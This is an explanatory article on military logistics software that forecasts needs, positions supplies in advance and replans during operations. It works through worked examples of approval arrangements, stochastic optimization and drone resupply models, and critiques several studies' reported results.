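# Military logistics software that positions supplies and changes plans without human approval

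## What does it mean for logistics software to act without approval?

Military logistics is the work of moving armed forces and keeping them supplied with fuel, ammunition, food, blood, spare parts and other goods. Software has kept records of this work for decades. Newer programs also forecast what units will need, propose where to place stocks in advance and revise the supply plan as events unfold. Some can issue the resulting orders without a person's approval. Few published accounts describe military software doing this in wartime. Most describe prototypes, exercises or intentions, and much of the measured evidence comes from civilian supply chains.

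Approval here means a person's consent to a particular decision before it takes effect. A delegated decision is one the software may carry out without that consent, within limits people set beforehand.

### What armies store in advance, and why

Armies preposition supplies, which means placing them near where forces may need them, before the need is certain. American stocks, which the government describes openly, are kept partly in depots ashore and partly on dedicated ships, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). They include complete sets of brigade equipment, munitions, fuel and food. Each of the Marine Corps' two squadrons of supply ships carries equipment and 30 days of supply for a brigade-sized force. *Battlefield Algorithm* (DeJesus, 2025) notes that the Army's Sagami depot in Japan holds medical supplies. Small forward sites and caches are nearer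 the fighting. Metal parts can stay in storage for years, but refrigerated red blood cells keep for only about six weeks, so a store of blood needs constant replacement.

Distance is the plainest reason to position supplies in advance. *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* (Aguirre, 2026) gives the distance from the US West Coast to Guam as over 6,000 miles, and heavy equipment that must cross an ocean arrives late. When US forces deployed to the Persian Gulf in 1990, Marine armoured units that drew on prepositioned equipment were there a month before armoured units whose equipment came by ship from the United States.

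An enemy can also attack supplies in transit. Military writers call supply under such attack contested logistics, and in *Contested Logistics and the "Last Unmanned Mile"*, Garvey, Lwin and colleagues (2026) warn that US forces in a Pacific war cannot assume safe access to their depots and supply lines. Prepositioning only partly solves this problem, because a big depot is a good target for long-range missiles. It is also expensive, and Lt. Gen. Christopher Mohan, the head of Army Materiel Command, said "you can have almost too much" of it, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Jury’s still out’ on future of Army’s mobile prepositioned stock* (2026). The Army has been moving equipment from a fleet of seven ships to bases in South Korea and the Philippines. The military has to keep revisiting where supplies should go, which is part of the appeal of software that can keep recomputing the answer.

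### Push, pull and the missing request

In pull supply, a unit asks for what it needs, while in push supply, somebody further back forecasts the need and sends the goods without a request. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Logistics*, a doctrine manual, favours push for routine needs and pull for rare or unexpected ones, and forces usually mix the two. Pull wastes less but depends on reliable communications, whereas push gives steady support but adjusts slowly when needs change.

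The manual's example of push is Khe Sanh in Vietnam, where in 1968 the Marines moved 14,000 tons of supplies over 77 days on a set schedule, under heavy threat. Its example of the danger of pull is Kut, in Iraq, where a British and Indian division ran out of food and surrendered in 1916. Kut is the weaker example because Ottoman forces had cut the routes to the town, and a better forecast would not have opened them. A more common problem with pull is that units request a little extra just in case, and the extra accumulates across a force into what the manual calls the "logistics snowball effect".

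The US services disagree, though less than it first appears, about whether to rely more on push or pull. The U.S. Air Force's *Push Logistics* (2025) presents pull as a peacetime method whose delays become dangerous under attack. It bases this on two tabletop exercises in which specialists talked through failures of communications, computers and transport. Such exercises expose gaps in procedure but cannot measure whether a forecast would have sent the right supplies. Major General Heidi Hoyle, writing for the Army in 2023, wanted to move from push to pull. However, she was criticizing the huge stockpiles the Allies built up in Normandy, and she too wanted supply that anticipates what a unit will need.

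There are two further arguments for sending goods without waiting for a request. General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, wants "randomized push logistics" so that an enemy cannot learn the routes, according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). Solis (2026), in *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage*, points out that a request is itself a risk, because it reveals what a unit intends and exposes its communications. Solis writes as if looking back from 2035, so the essay argues for what armies should build and is not evidence of what they already have.

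In a pull system, someone at the unit decides to request supplies. When software forecasts the need instead, a planner further back may be the only person who agrees to the shipment. But getting that planner's approval takes time and often a radio link, which forecasting was meant to save. If an enemy is jamming the headquarters, a correct forecast can sit in a queue while the unit runs out of supplies. A program that updates its forecast every hour, for every item and every unit, will also produce more proposals than a staff can read.

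### One fuel delivery in five steps

Engineers have a standard way of describing how much of a task a machine does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and argued that designers can automate each one to a different degree. For supply, it helps to divide selecting a decision into two steps, because drawing up options and choosing one are different jobs, often done by different people. The five steps are then gathering data, forecasting, generating options, choosing and executing.

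*NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (Olsen, 2026) gives a fuel example that can be followed through all five. A commander's screen shows that Bravo Company will need resupply in 18 hours and recommends a place to preposition the fuel. The system behind the screen, Next Generation Command and Control, is still a prototype. To illustrate with invented figures, Bravo might have 3,600 gallons above its safety reserve and burn 200 gallons an hour, so it would reach the reserve in 3,600 ÷ 200 = 18 hours. If loading a tanker and driving it forward takes six hours, 12 hours remain for approval. If Bravo attacks and its consumption rises by half, to 300 gallons an hour, it would reach the reserve in 12 hours, and the time for approval would be halved to six.

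When people gather fuel data, crews read their gauges and the company reports a total, perhaps twice a day. Sensors can report every few minutes, so the data is more current, but the sergeant who would have noticed a gauge stuck at full no longer checks the readings.

A planner who forecasts by hand multiplies the number of vehicles by a standard rate, then adjusts the result because she has heard that the company will attack at dawn. A program extrapolates from recent consumption and any other data it receives. If nobody has entered the attack, it still predicts 18 hours.

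Suppose the program then offers two delivery sites, one beside the main road and one in a wood that takes an hour longer to reach. A human planner might have suggested a third option, such as borrowing a tanker from the neighbouring battalion. When software draws up the options, the commander still makes the choice, but only from those it lists.

A decision to send fuel to one company usually affects others, because a tanker that goes to Bravo Company can't also go to Charlie Company. A program that ranks the options needs a number for how much Charlie's shortage matters, and someone must have set that number, possibly months earlier and for a different operation. A person making the choice sees the tradeoff and can be asked about it afterwards, but when the program chooses, its settings have already determined how to weigh the two companies' needs.

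Planning software executes a plan by issuing the order. It reserves the fuel, assigns the tanker and its crew, and sends Bravo the meeting point. A mistake affects only the plan until the order is issued and a convoy sets out. A soldier may well be driving the tanker. Driverless delivery, the "last unmanned mile" in Garvey and colleagues' title, is a separate technology that is also called autonomous logistics, and an army can have either one without the other.

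A system can therefore use sophisticated software to automate four of the steps and still move nothing until a person agrees. Yet even a very simple rule acts without approval if it sends a tanker whenever a hand-typed fuel figure drops below 1,000 gallons.

### Four arrangements, and what silence means in each

Parasuraman and colleagues graded the decision step on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales from Sheridan and Verplank's work on remotely operated undersea vehicles to current schemes for AI. For supply orders, the scale can be reduced to four arrangements.

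| Arrangement | Bravo's fuel | If nobody responds | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software recommends | The screen shows the best site; a planner writes and sends the order | No tanker leaves | 2 to 4 |
| It acts after approval | The software drafts the order and sends it once a planner agrees | No tanker leaves | 5 |
| It acts unless vetoed | The software announces the order and sends it after, say, 30 minutes unless a planner objects | The tanker leaves | 6 |
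| It acts and reports | The software sends the order, then informs the planner | The tanker has already left | 7 |

Above level 7 the reports thin out: the computer informs people only when they ask, or only when its own rules call for it.

When nobody responds, software that needs approval keeps a tanker parked, while software that only allows a veto sends it out. The two may work similarly in a quiet office, but a headquarters whose communications are jammed cannot object within a 30-minute veto window. The software then acts first and reports afterward, and the report also arrives late. An order that goes out because nobody objected is therefore a delegated decision that nobody consented to.

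The same forecasting engine can be used in any of the four arrangements. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes this point about AI agents, meaning AI models that take a series of actions through software tools towards a goal. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, and names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver signs off only on consequential actions, or on kinds of action picked out in advance, and helps when the agent gets stuck; the agent does everything else alone. An official who says that a human approves the software's orders may therefore mean all of them or a handful. The paper leaves open how an agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency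 stop, but has no other control.

Scope is a separate question from approval. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), which covers civilian supply chains, distinguishes authority (which decisions an agent may make) from autonomy (how independently it makes them). One program might cover every item in a depot but need a signature for each, while another might cover only batteries and never need one. For restocking and transport planning, the paper lists the typical human role as setting constraints and supervising execution, which means people delegate within limits rather than approve each order.

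These scales describe a system's design better than how people use it. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, a fellow researcher, that models of this kind may not match how operators behave in complex systems. For example, a design may require a planner to approve every order, but the planner may approve them without reading them on a busy night.

### A filter and an interceptor

A military workshop that reorders oil filters can use a very old rule, which is to order more when the stock falls to the expected use during the delivery time plus a margin. If the workshop uses four filters a week, delivery takes three weeks and the margin is five, the reorder point is 4 × 3 + 5 = 17. An error leaves spare filters on the shelf or a vehicle idle for a while. The next order can correct the error, and the decision recurs often enough for anyone to check how well the rule has worked. Each order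 also just restores a stock level that somebody has already agreed to. Konkel (2026) reports in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that nearly 200 bots run autonomously at that agency, but the count alone does not show whether their decisions are of this kind or weightier.

In April 2026, the commander of US forces in South Korea told a Senate committee that the United States was shipping interceptors for THAAD, a missile-defence system, from South Korea to the Middle East, according to *U.S. Moves Missile Defenses to Middle East* (Davenport, 2026). NOTUS's *Iran War Drains ‘Finite’ Munitions as China Threat Looms, Commander Says* put the number at up to 48, which is the full load of a typical battery (six launchers of eight missiles each) and half a year's output at the production rate of 96 a year. South Korea's president said that his government had objected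 but could not fully get its way. Some of the equipment that had left the country before the June 2025 strikes on Iran had still not returned. US officials told the Wall Street Journal that the shortages such moves left in Europe and Asia could take years to fill, according to a summary in The Jerusalem Post.

Davenport describes a decision made by people and doesn't mention software. A program could have forecast the shortage in the Middle East and worked out the shipping. It is much less clear what number the program would have used for Seoul's objection, or for the chance that North Korea would notice.

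Armed forces already mark this difference through release authority, the office or officer who can order stocks out of reserve. Ordering a filter is routine work for a supply clerk. But according to the U.S. Army's *APS-3 Floating Stock Deployment and RSOI*, the Army's floating stocks move only after the operations staff at Army headquarters, working with the national command authority, has agreed that they are needed. Changes to where the Army keeps its prepositioned stocks go up to the secretary of defense, Mohan said in an interview carried by Army Times.

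Olsen calls logistics a lower-risk place to build trust in AI because its decisions concern readiness and resupply rather than lethal action. That seems right for filters but less convincing for interceptors, because the theatre that gives them up has fewer missiles to stop the next attack. A decision about Bravo's fuel could be low-risk or high-risk, depending on whether the brigade has ten tankers left or one.

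## How does software decide where to put supplies before they are needed?

Software that prepositions supplies forecasts what units will need and chooses where to store it, allowing for the chance that the forecast may be wrong. The mathematics for making that choice is decades old. Most of the difficulty lies in the numbers people have to enter, nearly all of which become less certain in war.

### Forecasting from past demand

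The simplest forecast repeats the last period: if a brigade used 40 fuel filters last month, it will use 40 next month. Forecasters call this the naive forecast. A common refinement, exponential smoothing, blends the newest figure with the previous forecast. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest figure, the rule is

new forecast = 0.2 × latest demand + 0.8 × previous forecast

The blending keeps one odd month from distorting the plan, which is what a depot manager wants in peacetime. But suppose a unit that fires 100 shells a month in training goes to war and fires 1,000 a month. The forecast is 280 after one month of fighting, 424 after two and 539 after three, still little more than half of what the unit is firing. Giving recent demand more weight would help the forecast catch up faster, but it would also make it react more to random spikes in peacetime.

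War changes which items break as well as how often they break, and the first change is harder to forecast. Training wears out tracks and filters, but combat destroys parts that almost never wear out, and a forecast based on past demand puts the need for those parts close to zero. Such parts may make up most of the catalogue. According to *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026), 80% of the five million items that the US Defense Logistics Agency manages average zero demands a year. The agency forecasts with five statistical methods, each using a single variable such as past orders. Bella reports that the naive forecast is 50% accurate, three percentage points better than the agency's published forecast.

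Machine learning can use more variables, including maintenance schedules, unit movements and the weather, as well as better records of demand. In Bella's example, the Army uses ten widgets every week but orders 130 once a quarter, so a supplier who sees only the orders sees a spike four times a year. The Army now shares data on its internal consumption of parts for Bradley fighting vehicles. In trial simulations this made forecasts 8% more accurate for fast-moving items, but almost 80% of items showed no improvement. These gains are useful, but they are in predicting peacetime demand, and a model trained only on peacetime records has no examples of wartime demand.

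Planners can instead start from an assumed operation. *Analysis of Global Management of Air Force War Reserve Materiel* (Lynch, DeCicco and colleagues, 2021) recommends that the US Air Force use tools such as Lean-START, developed by the research organization RAND. A planner enters the number and type of aircraft, the length of the mission and how much risk is tolerable, and the tool lists the equipment and people required. This avoids extrapolating from training, but the list may not fit if a different operation happens. Since nobody knows which operation will happen, a careful planner enters several and then needs a way to choose one placement of supplies that suits them all.

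### Place now, learn later, pay for the difference

The standard method is called a two-stage stochastic programme. ("Programme" is an old word for a mathematical plan, and "stochastic" means that chance is involved.) In the first stage the planner places the stock. Then the real course of events becomes known, and in the second stage the planner makes whatever corrections are still possible, which are called recourse. The software looks for the placement with the lowest total cost on average:

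minimize over x: c(x) + Σ pₛ · Q(x, s)

Here x is the placement, meaning how much stock goes where, and c(x) is what it costs to buy and store the stock that way. Each s is a scenario, one possible course of events, with probability pₛ. Q(x, s) is the cost of the cheapest recourse if the stock is placed according to x and scenario s happens. Σ means that the software adds up pₛ · Q(x, s) over all scenarios. Finding each Q is itself an optimization, because the software has to work out the best set of corrective moves for that scenario.

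In an invented example, a planner has 100 pallets to divide between islands A and B, and puts x of them on A. There is a 60% chance that A will need 80 pallets and B will need 20. Otherwise the needs are reversed. Storage costs the same on both islands, so the planner can ignore c(x). Moving a pallet afterwards costs 3.

For any x from 20 to 80, the first scenario leaves A short by 80 − x pallets and the second leaves B short by x − 20. The expected cost is therefore

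0.6 × 3 × (80 − x) + 0.4 × 3 × (x − 20) = 120 − 0.6x

Each extra pallet on A, up to 80, reduces the expected cost by 0.6, so the best plan puts 80 there, at an expected cost of 72. Any more would only create a shortage on B in both scenarios.

A planner who worked from a single forecast would instead send 56 pallets, the average need on A (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56), and her expected cost would be 86.4. Her forecast is correct as an average, but A will actually need either 80 pallets or 20.

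### Five floods

Salmerón and Apte (2010), in *Stochastic Optimization for Natural Disaster Asset Prepositioning*, built a much larger model of this kind for hurricanes. They worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School and consulted emergency planners, but their test case is hypothetical. In the test, six areas in two regions might flood, and five towns can send help. In the first stage, the planner divides a budget of $30 million, mostly among warehouses, medical staff, shelters and space for aircraft to unload. The second stage covers the first 72 hours after the storm, when helicopters evacuate people who need urgent care, and trucks and aircraft bring supplies to people who stay.

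There are five scenarios. The first region floods severely (probability 0.2) or moderately (0.3), the second region floods severely (0.1) or moderately (0.2), or nothing floods (0.2). The main objective is to minimize expected deaths, which the model counts as

Σ pₛ × (urgent cases who are not saved + 37 × undelivered supplies)

with supplies measured in thousands of cubic feet. The figure of 37 is an assumption, equivalent to about one death for every metric ton that doesn't arrive. Moving displaced people to shelters is a secondary objective, which the model pursues only as far as it adds no more than 1% to expected deaths.

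The best plan has 1,376 expected deaths. Salmerón and Apte then tested plans that prepare for only one scenario. Preparing for the severe flood in the first region makes the result 47% worse on average, because the help ends up too far from the second region. Preparing for an average of the four floods leads to 256% more deaths, or about 4,900. The average flood has only about half as many urgent cases as the worst one, so a plan that copes with it probably seems to prevent enough deaths, and the remaining money goes to shelters. This plan leaves 42% fewer displaced people without a place.

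Perfect foresight would cut deaths by only 24% compared with the best plan. In this test, planning for several scenarios instead of their average saved many more lives than perfect foresight would have saved beyond that. The data are invented and the ratio would differ elsewhere, but the result is a reason to doubt that a better forecast is always what a supply planner needs most.

Salmerón and Apte explain that the method requires the probabilities to match how often the events really occur, no two events to happen at once unless the planner adds a scenario for the combination, and the stocks to survive for the next event. Problem size also limits the method. A laptop solved the test case in about a second for each objective, but a version with 40 areas, 20 relief towns and 25 scenarios was too big to load.

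These conditions are at least roughly reasonable for hurricanes, because meteorologists have records of past storms and a storm's path doesn't depend on where the warehouses are.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

There is no equivalent record for the next war. *Global Combat Support Basing* (McGarvey, Tripp and colleagues, 2010) traces the US Air Force's storage arrangements to the Cold War, when planners thought they could predict where forces would deploy and stored equipment there. McGarvey and colleagues looked for a set of storage sites that would suit less predictable deployments, cost less in total and still work if the Air Force lost access to one of them.

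Salmerón and Apte's hurricane model minimizes deaths within a fixed budget, whereas the RAND model that McGarvey and colleagues used minimizes the cost of getting equipment to each base by fixed deadlines. The planner therefore doesn't have to put a price on a late delivery, although someone still has to choose the deadlines.

Lynch and colleagues, who review this work, distinguish between robust and reliable sets of storage sites. A robust set can meet the demands of many different contingencies, while a reliable set can still meet demands after losing one or more of its sites. An army could have either without the other. For example, a single huge depot in a central position might serve a dozen possible wars but be useless after one missile strike. RAND's *Defining and Evaluating Reliable Options for Overseas Combat Support Basing* (2009), a doctoral dissertation, developed models to calculate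 the extra cost of each level of reliability.

Spreading stock out can also make deliveries faster. In a hypothetical example from Lynch and colleagues, equipping every forward base to begin operating took until day 13 with moderately dispersed stores. It took four days longer with a central store and the same transport.

Another response is to look for a plan that does tolerably well across a wide range of futures, rather than the plan with the best average result. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016) applied this approach, called robust decision making, in a proof of concept on the mix of air-launched munitions that the United States should buy.

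In the two-island example, the cautious choice is to split the stock evenly. The planner then has to move 30 pallets whichever scenario happens, at a cost of 90. If she instead sends 80 pallets to A and the less likely scenario happens, she has to move 60 of them, at a cost of 180. The even split costs 18 more on average than the 80/20 split but halves the worst-case cost. It also doesn't depend on the figure of 0.6, which helps if that figure was a guess.

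### An enemy who goes for the bigger pile

Now give the islands an enemy. With probability 0.2 it destroys half of whichever stock is larger, and each lost pallet costs 10. To keep the sums short, leave out any extra moves that the losses would cause. If A has the larger stock, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 × x/2 = x, and the total becomes

120 − 0.6x + x = 120 + 0.4x

Each extra pallet on A beyond 50 now adds 0.4 to the cost instead of saving 0.6. The best plan is to split the stock evenly.

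| Pallets on A and B | Expected cost, no enemy | Worst case, no enemy | Expected cost with the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 72 | 180 | 152 |
| 56 and 44 | 86.4 | 108 | 142.4 |
| 50 and 50 | 90 | 90 | 140 |

The best plan is still 80/20 if the chance of an attack is below 12%, and it switches to 50/50 above 12%, with no intermediate split at any probability. If an intelligence analyst raised an estimate from 11% to 13%, software with permission to act on the new figure would move 30 pallets without human approval, although few analysts would claim to know the chance of an attack that precisely.

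### Twenty assets in the Pacific

A simulation paper from August 2026 applies these ideas to military bases. It studies how to decide where to put military assets before anyone knows what the conflict will be, which it calls the posture and sustainability allocation problem. The paper is relevant to human approval because its design includes an "automated mode" that executes the top-ranked placement. The abstract reports gains of 25.1%, 19.8% and 158%. All three figures follow from the paper's tables, but each depends on conditions that a buyer of such software would want to know about.

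The paper's four authors include the founder of Anote, a New York AI company with federal clients. The founder and two of the co-authors also wrote *Improving Retrieval for RAG based Question Answering Models on Financial Documents* (Setty, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), which Anote lists as its own research. A commercial interest doesn't make the arithmetic in the four-author paper wrong. That paper also prints its null and negative results in full, which makes it possible to check the rest.

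The basic set-up has 20 assets (aircraft, fuel depots, maintenance crews, munitions and medical units) and five Indo-Pacific bases, each with room for five assets and a strategic value between 0.78 and 0.95. Over ten steps, the assets deteriorate, and the simulation repairs and resupplies them according to fixed rules. The paper compares three ways of placing the assets.

The greedy method fills bases in order of value. Twenty assets exactly fill four bases, so the fifth, Diego Garcia, gets nothing. The scenario-weighted method reduces each base's value according to the average threat to it across the scenarios, then fills bases in order of reduced value. The adversary-aware method starts the same way, then places the assets again as if an enemy had seen the placement and shifted its attacks towards it. It repeats this step until the placement stops changing or it has completed ten rounds.

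The 25.1% comes from comparing the greedy method with random placement, and random placement wins. The score is

efficiency = readiness × coverage ÷ log(cost + 2)

where coverage is the share of bases that have at least one asset. Readiness and cost come out identical for both methods, because the repair rules take no account of where anything is. Random placement uses all five bases and the greedy method uses four, and 1.00 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25. So the entire gap comes from the coverage term. By the same formula, the greedy method could close it by sending one asset out of 20 to Diego Garcia, and a medical unit would do as well as a squadron. Whether that would make the force any better prepared is a separate matter, and the score can't settle it.

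When the enemy prefers valuable bases, the scenario-weighted method beats the greedy one by 19.8% with five scenarios, 15.3% with 20 and 9.9% with 100. Because the threat rises with a base's value, the best base (0.95) is worth only about 0.27 after the discount for threat, while Diego Garcia (0.78) is worth about 0.32. The greedy method fills the wrong bases and then has to move assets out of danger. The advantage disappears when the threat is the same everywhere.

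The paper concludes from this decline that planners need only five to 20 well-chosen scenarios, and that going beyond 20 changes the gain by less than one percentage point. But its table shows the gain falling by more than five points between 20 and 100 scenarios. It seems more likely that the gain shrinks because the method is scored on the same scenarios it used to choose the placement, and with only five, it can fit quirks specific to those scenarios. If so, the figure for 100 scenarios is the better estimate of the method's benefit, and the shrinking gain is a reason not to rely on small sets.

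The 158% figure for the adversary-aware method comes from an experiment that allows all 20 assets to go to one base. The planner assumes a 95% chance of no attack and a 5% chance of a devastating attack on Kadena, the most valuable base. The scenario-weighted method puts everything at Kadena. An enemy that always sees the placement is then certain to attack Kadena, which cuts the method's efficiency from 0.062 to 0.022. The adversary-aware method accounts for this response, puts the assets at the second-best base and scores 0.058.

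This example illustrates well how an enemy can exploit a planner's false sense of safety, but it is weaker as a measurement because the enemy in the model can choose only among scenarios the planner has written down. None of those scenarios includes an attack on the second-best base, so assets there are perfectly safe in the model, although a real enemy could attack that base.

With other beliefs about the threat, the adversary-aware method did either no better or much worse than the simpler method. When threats were already concentrated on valuable bases and the enemy saw everything, its efficiency was about 0.026, against 0.065 for the simpler method. The loop had failed to settle, and it sent assets back towards the base under threat. The paper describes these losses as small, although each is slightly larger than the gain behind the 158% figure.

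One of the paper's later experiments measured computing time, which stayed under a thousandth of a second even with 200 assets and 30 bases. The method is this fast because it ranks bases instead of solving the whole optimisation problem, as the hurricane model does. The paper infers that the real bottlenecks are the quality of the scenarios and the availability of commanders, and treats this as good news for the software. It is also a reason for caution about the automated mode, because removing the commander speeds up the process without improving the scenarios.

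In the same experiment, the most cautious setting raised readiness in the worst conditions by 18% but lowered the average value of the bases in use by 10.7%. The paper states that most of this gain in readiness is possible with a loss in average value of under 3%, but in its table a 2.1% loss brings only about a fifth of the gain.

The last experiment compared five methods on eight Indo-Pacific and six European bases, using attack scenarios that the methods had not seen. Every method that accounted for the threat beat the greedy one, by 8% to 24%. The adversary-aware method came last among them in both regions, and a simple rule that scores each base by its worst scenario came first. When the scenario weights changed, the adversary-aware method was more stable in the Indo-Pacific but slightly less stable in Europe, which only partly supports the paper's defense of it as the more stable method.

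Using 20 scenarios also gave exactly the same placements as using their average. The ranking method combines threats linearly, so averaging them first doesn't change the result. In the hurricane study, by contrast, planning for the average worked very badly, because spare medical staff in one flood can't make up for missing staff in another, and the average hides this. Software can therefore accept a long list of scenarios without getting any benefit from them, and a commander couldn't tell this from the screen.

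The paper supports only a modest, believable conclusion, that supplies should not go first to the most valuable bases if the enemy values them too. Its results all come from simulations with invented values and threats, and no force is known to have used its method.

### What the objective leaves out

A program's objective function is the number it is designed to minimize or maximize. The program gives no weight to anything the function leaves out.

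The August 2026 paper reports one such gap in its own model, which treats the assets at a base as independent of each other. The model therefore gives the same score to aircraft stored beside their fuel as to aircraft on one island and fuel on another. The hurricane model handles this better because it counts a rescue helicopter as useless without medical staff to receive the patients, but it leaves out other things, such as donations that arrive after the disaster.

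Politics is harder to include in an optimization model. A host country may object when stocks leave, as Seoul did, or may want them removed. In *Positioning War Reserve Materiel Requires a Flexible, Global Approach*, Amouzegar, McGarvey and colleagues argue that a stable and accessible site may be worth having even if transport from it costs more, and that ships, though more expensive than warehouses, are useful if a host denies access. Lynch and colleagues handle such risks with a separate tool that rates countries on political, economic and strategic factors. A planner reads the ratings and may then change the optimization model's inputs. Lynch and colleagues also point out that visible stocks can help deter an enemy, a benefit that a model of delivery times would not capture.

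Lynch and colleagues describe a RAND comparison of places to store sets of air base equipment for US forces in Europe. The cheapest option was six sites in Eastern Europe, which would have cost less than a third as much as storage in the United States. The researchers ruled it out because they assumed that the Air Force would not put all of its equipment so close to the threat. The cost differences among the other European options were negligible. A program that could act without approval and was set to minimize cost, with no rule about distance from the enemy, would have chosen the six sites.

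Once the missing factor is added to the objective, it needs a weight, and the choice of weight can change the plan. Salmerón and Apte tripled the number of deaths per unit of undelivered supplies in their model, from 37 to 111, and kept the floods, budget and helicopters the same. In the best plan, spending on medical capacity fell from $4.2 million to about $0.2 million, spending on warehouses rose, and about 1,000 fewer urgent cases were evacuated on average. Salmerón and Apte call the choice of scenarios and penalties "probably the most delicate aspect of the input data", and they leave the probabilities to experts or emergency planners.

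In a large organization, several people have a claim to set the software's priorities, and they want different things. Bella observes that budgets weigh more heavily on planning towards the top of the US defence department, while readiness weighs more heavily closer to the units. One of the agency's experimental forecasting models lets managers adjust which characteristics of an item count most. Lynch and colleagues report that an earlier RAND team recommended pooling the Air Force's reserves worldwide after finding savings of up to 30% in one likely scenario. The Air Force declined, partly because regional commanders were reluctant to give up authority over their stocks. Their reluctance was reasonable, because a worldwide optimizer has to weigh regions against each other with a preset number, as the fuel program did with Bravo and Charlie, and commanders who give up their stocks also lose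 their say over that number.

The two-island example also has a threshold, at a penalty of 6 per lost pallet. The even split was best because the penalty was 10. With the same enemy, any penalty below 6 makes the 80/20 split best again. If a supply officer enters 5, perhaps because a pallet costs that much to replace, the software sends 80 pallets to island A. If the officer enters 7 because the pallets hold blood and the next ship is three weeks away, it sends 50.

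## How does software change a supply plan during an operation?

A supply plan starts to go out of date as soon as the first truck leaves. Software replans, or changes the plan while people are carrying it out, in a repeating cycle. It takes in new data, updates its estimates, checks whether the plan still works, repairs or replaces it, and produces new orders. *Asynchronous Dynamic Replanning in a Multiagent Planning Architecture* (Wilkins and Myers, 1996) describes programs that did all of this while continuing to respond to changes.

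In one cycle, for example, Bravo Company has 3,600 gallons of fuel above its reserve, which should last 18 hours, and a tanker is due in 14. A new reading then shows that consumption has risen from 200 to 300 gallons an hour, which cuts the estimate to 12 hours. The plan fails the check because Bravo will reach its reserve two hours before the tanker arrives. At 250 gallons an hour, the fuel would have lasted 14.4 hours and the plan could have stayed the same. Without this check, the program would rewrite orders every time a fuel reading changed.

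A repair is a small change that makes the plan work again. Suppose Charlie Company has fuel for 20 hours and a tanker due in 10. The program can send that tanker to a company that needs fuel sooner and send that company's tanker to Charlie, which changes the destinations of only two crews. Replanning from scratch means computing every delivery again. The new plan might be better, for example if a single trip can serve both companies and free a tanker, but it might also give new orders to a dozen crews, some of whom have already loaded. Repair is usually quicker and less disruptive, but a plan that has been repaired 20 times can be much worse than a new one. A reasonable compromise is to repair when possible and replan from scratch at set times or when no repair works.

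### Plan a week, order a day

Programs that replan at set times often use a rolling horizon. For example, a program might plan the next seven days but issue orders only for the first. The next day, it makes a new seven-day plan using the latest data.

The later days of a seven-day plan affect what the software delivers today, even though most of the orders for those days will change. Suppose a depot has 10,000 gallons of fuel and expects no more until the day after tomorrow. The companies have room for 6,000 gallons today, and an attack tomorrow will need 8,000 from the depot. A one-day plan would fill every tank today, leaving the depot 4,000 gallons short for the attack. A seven-day plan would deliver only 2,000 gallons today to keep 8,000 for the attack.

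With a seven-day horizon, the program may plan to leave no fuel for day eight if it assigns no value to what is left over. Designers can require a minimum closing stock or assign a value to leftover fuel, but either way someone has to choose the number. A longer horizon postpones the problem but requires more computing and relies more on distant forecasts.

### When a drone is worth more than its load

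Another approach is to estimate in advance how much each possible situation is worth. The usual mathematical model for this is a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states of the supply system, the decisions available in each, the chance that a decision leads to each next state, and the reward for each decision. A policy is a rule that gives a decision for every state. Under the best policy, the value J of a state S satisfies

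J(S) = max over x: [C(S, x) + γ · E J(S′)]

Here C(S, x) is the expected immediate reward from decision x, S′ is the next state, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. This equation covers an endless series of decisions, unlike the two-stage model, which has one placement and one round of corrections.

Computers can solve the military inventory routing problem exactly only when it is very small. McKenna (2015), in *Using Approximate Dynamic Programming to Solve the Military Inventory Routing Problem*, found exact solutions for up to three outposts. With 12 outposts and 12 possible stock levels at each, there are 12¹², or almost nine trillion, combinations of stock levels alone. Approximate dynamic programming therefore uses a formula instead of a table that lists a value for every possible situation. The formula weights each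 feature of the situation, such as the number of vehicles left, and the computer adjusts the weights through many simulated decisions.

*Approximate dynamic programming for the military inventory routing problem* (McKenna, Robbins and colleagues, 2019) tests this method on cargo drones that supply outposts in an invented operation based on Afghanistan. Each outpost has about 50 soldiers, uses a ton of supplies every six hours and can store 12 tons. A drone takes two tons to one outpost and returns within six hours, if it survives. Its chance of surviving each leg depends on the outpost and ranges from 99% to 100% in low-threat periods and from 80% to 100% in high-threat periods. When an outpost is about to run out, a ground convoy refills it, but only air deliveries count towards the reward.

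The learned policy was compared with a simple rule that sends drones wherever they can deliver the most in the next six hours, ignoring their value for later deliveries. If a drone has an 80% chance of surviving each leg, a flight delivers 1.6 tons on average and has a 36% chance of losing the drone. In the best run, the learned weights put the value of one more drone at about 49 tons of later deliveries. By that estimate, the flight would sacrifice an average of about 17.5 tons of later deliveries to deliver 1.6 tons now, but the simple rule would still send the drone.

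In that run, eight drones served nine outposts for three simulated months, mostly under low threat. The learned policy delivered about 1,850 tons by air, compared with 374 for the simple rule, and reduced ground convoys from 235 to 113. It met 57% of demand. The simple rule met 18% according to the abstract, but the results table implies about 12%.

Across 68 runs with different conditions and training settings, the learned policy delivered significantly more than the simple rule in 21 runs and significantly less in 36. When training combined the two better techniques, the learned policy won 13 of 17 runs. It won all nine runs with nine or 12 outposts, but only four of the eight with 15. In a preliminary test with 27 outposts, the simple rule delivered three times as much as the learned policy.

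The amount of training could also determine whether the learned policy outperformed the simple rule. In two runs with the same 15 outposts, four drones and threat conditions, the learned policy delivered 201 tons after training on 30,000 simulated decisions and 786 tons after 210,000. The simple rule delivered 458 tons. A unit given the less-trained policy would have delivered more with the simple rule, but could have discovered this only by testing the policy against a simpler method.

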